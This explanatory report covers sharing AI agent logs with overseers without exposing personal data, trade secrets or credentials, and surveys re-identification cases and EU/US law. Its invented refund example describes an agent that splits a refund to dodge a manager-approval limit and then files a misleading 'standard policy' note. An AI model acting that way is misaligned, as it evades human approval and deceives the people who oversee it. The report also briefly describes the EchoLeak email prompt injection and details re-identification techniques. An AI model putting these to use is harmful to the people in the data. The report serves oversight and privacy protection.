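# Sharing AI agent logs with regulators and auditors without exposing sensitive data

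## What agent logs contain and why outsiders need them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by operating other software. It may search files, send messages, run code or make payments, and each step depends on the results of the last. The software around the model logs this work as it happens. A trace is the step-by-step record of one agent run, and a transcript is the readable form of that record.

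The developer (the company that builds the model), the deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to work) or both keep the traces. A regulator may want to read them to learn whether an agent followed the law, and an investigator may want to learn why it deleted a customer's files. This report uses "overseer" for everyone outside the company who examines its agents: regulators, auditors, independent evaluators and incident investigators. Sharing traces with overseers is difficult because a single trace can hold a customer's medical history, a working password and a company's trade secrets, sometimes within a few lines of each other.

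### One refund, step by step

An invented example shows the parts of a trace. An online lamp shop has an agent that handles refunds. A manager must approve any refund above $100, but the agent gets around that rule.

| Step | Part of the trace | What the record holds | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, then the shop's: a manager must approve refunds above $100, and customers who spend over $2,000 a year may keep faulty goods | Developer's secrets; deployer's business information |
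| 2 | User request | Dana Reyes gives her order number and home address and asks for her $180 back, because the lamp arrived broken | User's personal data |
| 3 | Tool call | The agent searches the shop's mailbox for the order number | User's personal data |
| 4 | Tool result | Two emails: Dana's photo of the lamp, and a note from her neighbour Tom Hale, with his phone number, saying that he took in the parcel while she was in hospital | Data about a third party; user's health |
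| 5 | Chain of thought | The reasoning text notes that $180 needs a manager, that no manager is online, and that two refunds of $90 would each go through | Developer's secrets |
| 6 | Tool call | The agent sends the payment service two refund orders of $90, each with the shop's secret key | Passwords and keys |
| 7 | Tool result | The payment service accepts both refunds on the one order | An unpatched security hole |
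| 8 | Final answer | The agent tells Dana that her money is on its way and files a note for the shop: refund completed under standard policy | User's personal data |
| All | Metadata | Times, model version, session number, amount of text processed | Developer's secrets (scale of runs) |

According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log includes the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any user writes to it) and the chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers). It also includes tool calls (requests to other programs), the results of those calls, error codes and, if the run was a test, the agent's score. Several of the researchers work at the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

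Suppliers have begun to agree on names for the parts of an agent log. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for such logs, has separate fields for system instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results, and attaches a privacy warning to each. According to the warnings, messages are "likely" to contain sensitive information and the other fields "may" contain it. The list has no such warning for counts of how much text was processed, although a developer may well regard those as secret.

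Real traces are far longer than Dana's, in which the refund took three tool calls. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of coding agents working on public software projects. The sessions with a usable log averaged 45.6 tool calls.

### What makes a trace sensitive

Dana chose to write to the shop, but her neighbour Tom never used its agent and probably doesn't know that it read his email. His name and number are now in the log. Any agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar or a shared folder will collect information about people like him. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted invented personal details in a mailbox that an agent managed, then had someone other than the owner ask for the emails. The agent handed them over, including an unredacted social security number and bank account number. A full trace of that run would contain these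 details at least twice, once in the emails the agent retrieved and once in its reply.

Passwords and keys get into traces because agents need them to log in to other systems. *Soei* (2026), a paper on record-keeping for coding agents, searched five months of one programmer's sessions and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45. Only 44 of the 1,326 records with such strings were human prompts; the rest were messages and tool calls in which the agents had repeated them. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a much lower rate for 230,935 session logs from a security company's agent software, with users pasting a credential into a prompt in 1,059 of them, or 0.46%. But that figure counts only what users pasted in, and prompts made up about 3% of the affected records in *Soei*, so it probably understates the share of logs that contain credentials. Some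 of the keys in the security logs were unrelated to the users and had been copied by the agents from other people's web pages.

The shop's approval limit and its rule for big spenders are business information, useful to a rival and even more useful to a fraudster. Mayoral-Vilches found this kind of material more often than credentials. Users had pasted internal server names, storage locations or customers' subdomains into 1,758 sessions. The company behind the dataset recommends privately hosted models and has a commercial interest in them, which is a reason to be cautious about its conclusions and, to a lesser extent, its counts.

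The developer's secrets are its instructions, the raw reasoning and the metadata, which over many traces would show how much its customers use the model. A competitor can also learn from a trace as a worked example of how to do a job. *RedAct* (2026) measured this by letting an agent look up other agents' traces before it attempted a task. The agent's success rate was 4.2 to 5.3% higher with raw traces than with versions that hid the know-how, so a competitor could gain a modest advantage from work the developer paid for.

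Publishing a trace can also be dangerous even when it harms no one's privacy. Dana's trace shows that the payment service checks each refund against the limit but never checks their total. Until someone fixes that, anyone who reads the trace can exceed the limit the same way. For the same reason, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a study of the services that relay requests between coding agents and models, leaves malicious commands out of the sample records it prints. It keeps the structure around them, and qualified researchers can ask for the complete set.

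### What each overseer needs

An auditor who checks compliance wants to know whether the agent kept to a rule. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists what the auditor needs to know: where the records came from, which version of the policy applied, what permissions the agent had, and which decisions the company kept on file. For the refund, the auditor needs to see the $100 limit, the two amounts and that the approval is missing. The auditor doesn't need Dana's name, but does need to see that both payments belong to one order. If Tom complained, he would need much less: the action that involved him, who was responsible for it, and a way to have it corrected.

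Incident investigators need more, because they are after causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as training, the system prompt or the code around the model;
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page;
- cognitive errors, where the agent fails to notice, understand, decide or act properly. (The authors use the term for observable failures and do not assume a human-like mind.)

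They then match each part of the log to the causes it can reveal. User prompts and outside information can reveal causes in the context, and logs of the surrounding code can reveal causes in the system. The reasoning text, the agent's actions and the metadata can reveal all three kinds of cause. An investigator who saw only the two $90 payments to Dana could not tell whether they were a workaround or a clerical slip, but the chain of thought shows which.

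EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of a failure that is hard to diagnose without this material. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had misidentified the hidden commands as the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures may well need different fixes. An investigator would have to see the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning to determine which one occurred.

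Evaluators often want to know how common a behaviour is. To find out, they run scanners, which search many transcripts automatically, either by matching words or by having a language model read them. In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, agents had done worse than expected on a set of hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found agents refusing to take key steps, often saying they were too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. A company could share a keyword count at little risk to anyone, but in this case the count would have been wrong.

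### Why the company's own account may not be enough

A report by the developer or deployer cannot replace outside access to the traces, even though that company knows its systems best, because such reports start from material like the refund agent's own note to the shop, "completed under standard policy". Shi and DiFranzo warn that a summary can hide the point at which the decisive action took place, and that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the check on its own work. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their technical detail. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, and 4 clearly showed that whoever or whatever validated the result was independent. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so these counts measure disclosure, not practice.

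Ezell and colleagues also note that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have little incentive to share some of what they find. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the commentator thezvi complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report left the most important questions mostly unanswered, and found far more information in an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

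The finished work also shows an outsider little about how the agent worked. Richards and colleagues point out that a proposed code change shows what the agent produced, but not which files it read, which commands it ran or what it did when a test failed.

A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer who reads in the trace that no manager was online should still check the staff rota.

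### Taking out the names

The obvious remedy is de-identification, which means removing whatever points to a person or an organisation. The resulting version of the trace, made for someone outside the company, is called an export. Often the editor replaces the real identifier with a pseudonym, a stand-in that stays the same throughout. If Dana becomes "Customer 17" at every mention, a reader can still see that both refunds went to one person. Re-identification means working out who a de-identified record is about. This is still possible with pseudonyms because, as SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* explains, anyone with the right additional information can link the data back to the individual.

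People can be identified by more than their names. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses a definition of personally identifiable information that includes anything that can distinguish or trace a person when combined with other information. Its 2023 guidance on government datasets notes that removing identifying details was considered sufficient protection for decades, until research from the mid-1990s onwards showed otherwise. British guidance is similar. The law firm Taylor Wessing highlights two signs from it that a person is identifiable, even to a reader who does not know their name. The reader can single out that person's records from everyone else's, or can link records about the same person. The ICO, the UK regulator, does not require zero risk, but its *About this guidance* (2025) says the chance of identifying someone should be "sufficiently remote".

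A reader can learn a fact about someone without identifying their record. Suppose Customer 17's record mentions a hospital stay, and a reader recognises the customer as Dana because they know she returned a lamp in March. This is re-identification, and it also reveals her hospital stay. Now suppose that an export covers four unnamed customers from one village, all of whom had been in hospital. Anyone who knows that Dana is among the four learns about her stay, even without knowing which record is hers.

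Tom's phone number, the hospital and the payment key can be deleted from the refund trace because an overseer does not need them to judge whether the agent broke the rule. Three other details are also sensitive, but the overseer does need them. The $100 limit is the shop's business information. The reasoning that proposes the split is the developer's secret and could show others how to commit fraud. The order number, which ties the two payments together, points to Dana. Without these three details, the trace shows only two ordinary $90 refunds. The details that show what went wrong are often sensitive, and removing them does not guarantee privacy. In an experiment reported in *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), standard redaction hid the evidence that an agent had used the wrong customer's records and still left customers identifiable.

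People who publish agent logs for research can avoid this. TraceLab, a dataset of programmers' agent sessions, omits all prompts, tool inputs and agent output, which in Dana's case would leave little beyond the metadata. *RealClawBench* (2026) draws its test tasks from employees' real agent sessions. Human reviewers checked every case for privacy and rejected those they could not make safe without changing the meaning, but an incident investigator cannot reject a case and use another.

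## How supposedly anonymous records have been traced back to people

Organisations have published de-identified records for decades, and researchers and journalists have repeatedly identified the people in them. Hardly any of these records came from AI agents, but they contained the same kinds of detail as an agent trace, such as dates, places, purchases, searches and conversations. These cases are therefore a fair guide to which parts of a trace can still identify someone once the names are gone.

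### A governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers records of the employees' hospital visits. It deleted names and addresses but kept each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code (the American postcode). The governor, William Weld, assured the public that the deletions protected patients' privacy.

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, looked for Weld's record. She knew he lived in Cambridge, a city of 54,000 people and seven ZIP codes, and she bought its voter list for $20. The list included names, addresses, ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so she took the hospital record with the same birth date, sex and ZIP code to be his. A voter list leaves out everyone who hasn't registered, so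 the match alone didn't prove the record was Weld's, but newspapers had also reported his hospital stay.

In an early paper on this kind of matching, Sweeney concluded that the risk depends on both the contents of the released data and what else the recipient can find. She later estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. An agent that books medical appointments or checks identity documents would record all three for every customer. Deleting names from its traces would do little to protect those customers, just as it did little to protect Weld.

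### Searches that describe the searcher

AOL's search logs are the closest precedent for agent traces because people revealed their identities through what they typed. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers, with each username replaced by a number. The searches came from roughly 658,000 users over three months, according to Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*.

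The New York Times traced AOL user No. 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006) quotes the article, which says she had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several people with the surname Arnold and homes sold in one housing development. privacylawyer.ca's *Users identifiable by AOL search data* (2006) quotes other searches of hers, including "numb fingers" and "60 single men".

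The numbers AOL substituted for usernames kept each person's searches together, and a few hundred searches add up to a description of someone, so people could be identified without anyone decoding the numbers. Traces prepared for an overseer carry the same risk. A label like "Customer 17" is useful because it links one customer's records, but those linked records can reveal who the customer is, as the searches under No. 4417749 did.

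The reporters wrote that finding Arnold had not taken much investigating, but they still had to do the work themselves. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of work to an AI agent with web access. They chose 40 AOL search histories in which users kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which users had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers picked promising cases, so the one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all AOL users, but the result shows that people could still be identified from the logs twenty years later.

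An agent's trace contains searches too. The refund agent ran only one, on the shop's mailbox, but a personal assistant might run hundreds. Unlike AOL's logs, its trace would also include the text of whatever it found.

### A few film ratings

Two months after AOL's release, Netflix published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. Netflix was more careful than AOL, and its data held only ratings and dates. The company said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data.

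Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found little sign of the alterations and tested how much an attacker would need to know. Their program scores every record by how well it fits a few facts about one subscriber. Films that few people have rated count for more. Each film's weight is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The attacker's ratings and dates need only be close, and some can be wrong. The program picks the best-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match.

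An attacker could single out 99% of the Netflix records using eight ratings per subscriber, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Releasing only a sample of subscribers did not protect them much, because when the researchers deleted a subscriber's record and ran the search again, the program usually reported correctly that the person was missing.

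A few facts are enough to identify a record because each one eliminates most of the remaining records. If each fact independently has a one-in-ten chance of fitting a wrong record, the expected number of wrong records that fit all m facts is 480,189 × 0.1^m, which is 48 after four facts and about 0.005 after eight. A dataset ten times as large would require only one more fact. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove more generally that the number of facts required grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

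Researchers used ratings that people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users. Those records also revealed films the users had not rated publicly, which in turn revealed their apparent political preferences.

Ko and colleagues repeated this attack as well, with a pool of 1,000 records. Given two ratings with dates that were off by up to three weeks, GPT-5 chose the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% for the original method with a 14-day tolerance. The pool was much smaller than Netflix's, so these figures are not comparable with the 68%. But the agents worked from plain instructions, without an algorithm designed for the job.

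Agent traces contain many dated events. A neighbour who knows roughly when Dana bought a lamp and when she complained about it could use those two dates to search for her trace. Rounding the timestamps to the nearest week would do little to stop a search that tolerates errors of two weeks.

### Codes that can be reversed

In 2014 New York City released records of more than 170 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. The city had disguised the licence numbers of cabs and drivers with a hash, a function that turns any input into a fixed-length string of characters. Nobody can reverse a good hash directly, but the same input always gives the same output, so an attacker can hash every possible licence number and match the results to the released records.

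The number on a New York cab followed one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Calculation | Possible numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, letter, two digits | 10 × 26 × 100 | 26,000 |
| Two letters, three digits | 26² × 1,000 | 676,000 |
| Three letters, three digits | 26³ × 1,000 | 17,576,000 |
| Total | | 18,278,000 |

A computer that calculates a million hashes a second, which is slow by modern standards, can get through the whole list in 18 seconds. Drivers' licence numbers had either six digits or seven digits starting with a 5, which adds two million possibilities and two seconds. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan noticed the weakness and recovered the numbers soon after the release.

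Passengers could be identified too, even though the data didn't list them. Anthony Tockar, another analyst, took press photographs of celebrities getting into cabs with the cab number visible, and looked up where they had gone and what they had paid. Tom, whose email the refund agent read, could be identified in a similar way. He has no account or customer number, but someone who knows when he took in a parcel could find him in the trace.

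A company that hashes the identifiers in its logs may be making the same mistake. At a million hashes per second, an attacker can try every six-digit order number in one second and every ten-digit phone number in under three hours. Email addresses are too varied to list in full, but an attacker with a marketing list can hash every address on it and see which hashes appear in the logs. The company can easily prevent this by giving each person a random number and keeping the lookup table private, or by mixing a secret key into the hash and guarding the key.

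In August 2016, Australia's health department published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of 10% of Australians, about 2.9 million people, for 1984 to 2014. It removed some rare events, shifted every date at random by up to two weeks, and encrypted the identity numbers of patients and of suppliers such as doctors, but the encryption was weak. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) describe how they read the department's account of its method, guessed the algorithm and recovered the suppliers' numbers. The department took the data offline in September. The researchers later learned that people had been discussing the weakness on Twitter for weeks.

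### Blurring the dates

Better encryption would have protected the doctors' numbers in the Australian data, but Culnane and colleagues identified patients from the unencrypted parts of the records. Teague first searched for herself. The data covered 17,310 women born in her year, of whom 59 had children in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those lived in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, these facts, which might appear on a Wikipedia page, would have been enough to identify her.

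The researchers then ran 43 searches based on births, sports injuries and operations reported in news stories and online biographies of well-known Australians. Seven searches returned exactly one record. Even a single match can be a coincidence, and one record that fitted a senator's age and a rare tuberculosis test turned out to be someone else's. The researchers compared their matches with national billing statistics where they could and judged that three or four of the seven were probably right. They could expect few matches, because nine in ten of the people they searched for would not have been in the sample.

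With the two-week shift, more than 55,000 mothers had a pattern of childbirth dates that no one else in the data could match. A 28-day shift would still have left 30,000 such mothers. A 90-day shift would have left more than 9,000 and made the dates of little use for research on pregnancy.

Another of their tests used the government payments listed for each patient. Of 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total that no one else shared. A health insurer with its own copy of those payments could match these records to its customers from the totals alone. Many companies similarly hold their own records of transactions that appear in an agent's traces. For example, the payment service that handled Dana's refund logged two $90 refunds on one order, seconds apart, under her name.

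*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), a later paper by the same team, says Australia's privacy regulator reported that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", although the researchers had already identified several with confidence. The attorney general tried and failed to make re-identification a crime. The paper also describes a second release of records, by the state of Victoria, in which the team again identified people.

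### Shared chats and published interviews

The first large exposures of AI conversations came from shared links, not attacks. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 it also offered a checkbox that made the shared page discoverable by search engines. That July, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations in Google's results. The pages did not show account names, but people had typed in their own names, workplaces and health problems. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had also listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Links that anyone can open are no safer for agent logs, so companies should not use them to send logs to regulators or auditors.

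In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work, with some details redacted. An AI interviewer had conducted the interviews, and 125 were with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one language model to pick out the 24 scientists who discussed published work and another to search the web for the publications. Li confirmed matches for six of the 24. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

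Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That distinction is reasonable if participants understood it, but the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or implied criticism of colleagues in their interviews, and employees' agent traces could easily reveal similar things.

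Three other teams have since tried to trace the same interviews back to people: Ko and colleagues; Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*; and Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*.

| Study | Interviews tried | Result | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed published work | 6 matched to publications | Manual comparison with the publications |
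| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 people named | Several clues plus public evidence |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 judged right, 2 wrong | Manual comparison with academic profiles |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 matches (3.4%) | Same person in at least three of four runs |

None of the teams had a list of the true names, so all of these counts are judgements. The last row is the best guide to the overall risk, which is low for most people but higher for scientists, because they describe their work in detail and then publish it under their names.

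### Matching text to names at scale

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. The users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They removed names, usernames and links from a summary of each person's posts and asked the agent to find the author on the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision) and it found 67% of the users (its recall). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

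In a larger test the team matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each person has revealed about themselves.
2. The summaries become embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and a search finds the 100 nearest accounts.
3. A model picks the likeliest of the 100 or declines, and a stronger model checks the choice.
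4. The attacker keeps only matches above a chosen level of confidence.

At 99% precision this found 45.1% of the people. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

Recall would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide their identity than for people who link their forum account to their CV. Precision also depends on how many people have a match to find. Suppose an export covers 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a matching profile online. An attacker who correctly names half of the 100 but wrongly names 1% of the other 9,900 ends up with 50 right names and 99 wrong ones. Attackers can raise precision by keeping only their surest matches. In a simulation with Reddit accounts, where only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, Lermen and colleagues still correctly identified 9% of those people at 90% precision.

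Wen and Li tested whether masking names makes people harder to identify. They had a model write 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit, and asked 15 model set-ups to identify the person. The five best set-ups succeeded in 47.0 to 48.3% of cases, and two of those five used models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Wen and Li then used a standard tool to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The masked interviews still contained ordinary phrasing, such as a job described alongside a project and a period of years.

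Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy on the sample from 75.1% to 34.2%. But an investigator could hardly use a trace containing false facts. The people in this experiment were unusually visible, many of them journalists, filmmakers and company founders. Across the set-ups, answers were both confident and correct for an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with many other people.

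An attacker can sometimes identify people without searching the web. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company with a user's past conversations could recognise new, anonymous ones. Part of their data came from programmers' sessions with coding agents, with file paths, links, usernames and project names removed. By comparing embeddings, they linked at least one anonymous session to the right person for about 50 to 75% of known users. They set the method to wrongly recognise at most 10% of strangers. The range is rough because the test included only about 30 programmers. For general chatbot users, with 500 to 1,500 people to recognise, they linked a session correctly for at most about 10% of known users. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

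Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a trace export, but it used only what the programmers typed. A full trace would also include the agent's actions and the files it read. Programmers return to the same project day after day, which may be why they were so much easier to recognise.

Guessing some of a person's traits takes even less effort than identifying them. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a freely downloadable model inferred users' countries and genders from cleaned chat logs, reaching both inferences within the first 5% of a user's history. It was often wrong about particular groups, classifying half of the women as men and failing to correctly identify anyone over 45. Such guesses can narrow a search, as Weld's sex and ZIP code did, or lead to the wrong person.

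Overseers could also identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 worked out who the shared person was in 70 to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0 to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude 4.5's average from 77% to 7% and made it slightly worse at the task. But when Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the model had already retrieved the name in 37% of the responses that withheld it. An overseer's own analysis tool could therefore leave behind a log with the name in it.

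### What the failures have in common

In nearly every case, a combination of details identified the person. Weld's birth date, Arnold's home town and a film rating were harmless alone, so a reviewer who checked each field separately would have approved them all. The publisher also had no control over the outside data used for matching, which was a voter list, a film website, a press photograph or an insurer's accounts. Reversible codes made things worse in New York and Australia, but AOL's users and the Australian patients were identifiable without reversing any codes. Leaving out individual records does not necessarily make a release safe either, because such records have been reconstructed from published census tables.

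Publishers could not take the data back. AOL withdrew its logs, but copies stayed online. One of the datasets that Pham and colleagues use contains more than 140,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared. The risk also grows after release because new outside data keep appearing. Li notes that some of the interviewed scientists had papers still under review, which will be searchable once published. This is a strong reason to give traces to a known overseer who can be held to conditions rather than publish them.

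Defenders of de-identification reply that the famous failures involved badly prepared data, and that many careful releases have had no known breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that Sweeney's results do not discredit the method. Some evidence supports them. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* reports that newspaper stories about hospital visits in Washington State led to the matching health record 43% of the time. The state then tightened its protections. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues made the same kind of match for 28.3% of names in Maine news stories and 34% in Vermont. The rates fell to 3.2% and 10.6% when they redacted the records to the Safe Harbor standard, which lists details that American health privacy rules require publishers to remove.

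Careful preparation lowers the risk a good deal, though one in ten is still a lot of patients. The absence of known breaches is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the breaches that become known are mostly those that researchers and journalists choose to publish. An insurer that matched the Australian bills to its customers would have had no reason to announce it. An agent that costs a dollar or two per person may also be able to identify people in a release that nobody had the patience to attack in 2010.

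The health releases were also tables, and an editor can shorten every birth date in a table to a year in one step. A conversation or a chain of thought has no equivalent step, because the identifying detail could be in any sentence.

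## Settling who may demand logs and what the law protects

Before a company shares a trace, it has to find out whether anyone can compel it to do so, whether privacy law or a contract forbids it, and who could later obtain the trace from the recipient. As of December 2026, the answers differ greatly between the European Union and the United States. EU law provides for access to logs, but much of it does not apply yet. American overseers depend mostly on state reporting laws, voluntary commitments and the courts.

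### What European regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its "provider".

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life |
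| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give a national authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) |
| 74 | Provider | Give authorities full access to documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks are not enough |

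Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes.

Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Dana's lamp shop would probably never have to meet them, because refunds are not on the list.

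A log that satisfies Article 12 may still hold much less than a trace. The recorded events must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the article does not mention prompts, tool results or chain of thought. A hiring agent's log could arguably comply by listing which candidates the agent rejected and when, without the reasoning behind the rejections.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include traces, though the article does not mention them. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Testing a model shows how it behaves now, so someone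 investigating last month's incident would still need the logs. Developers who break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company cannot refuse these requests merely because the material contains trade secrets. Article 78 instead requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, ask only for what is strictly necessary, store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The article makes exceptions, for instance for criminal proceedings.

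### Personal data in the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every disclosure of personal data. A duty under European law to hand over logs is one such ground, but a request from an American regulator, or from an auditor the company chose to hire, does not create that duty. The company would then usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and show that they outweigh the interests of the people in the log. Tom's email mentions that Dana was in hospital, which is health data and needs a further justification, such as a legal claim.

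The company must also disclose only what the purpose requires. An auditor checking the $100 rule does not need the whole mailbox search, so sending it could break the law even if the audit is legitimate. The company must normally tell people who their data will go to. This includes Tom, unless finding and informing people like him would take disproportionate effort.

Often the developer does not have the right to decide whether to share the trace. If the shop determines why and how the agent uses customers' data, the shop is the "controller" and the developer is a "processor" that acts on its instructions. The developer then needs the shop's agreement to share the trace, unless European or national law requires the developer to share it. Further rules apply if the overseer is outside the EU.

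Pseudonyms can ease these duties for the recipient. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. The company that holds the key must still treat the data as personal. An overseer should also be slow to claim that it has no reasonable means of identifying people, because an AI agent can now search for someone's name for a few dollars.

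### How a platform can object

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out a detailed procedure for disputes over access. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or minors. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. If the coordinator approves them, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

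The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and may do so only if it has no access to the data, or if sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.

Most companies that run agents are not platforms of this size, so Article 40 will rarely give anyone access to agent logs. Its procedure is still worth copying into an audit contract, because a company that objects must offer an alternative, and someone else decides whether the objection is sound.

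### American reporting laws and voluntary commitments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A split refund would fall far below that threshold. The report need only include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so California can learn of an incident without receiving any part of the trace. These reports are exempt from public-records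 requests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. The state's freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other commercial records if releasing them would substantially harm a company's competitive position.

The most immediate federal change is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may be choosing auditors before anyone has settled what to audit against.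 Since the Accord is not a statute, an auditor's access to traces will depend on its contract with the company.

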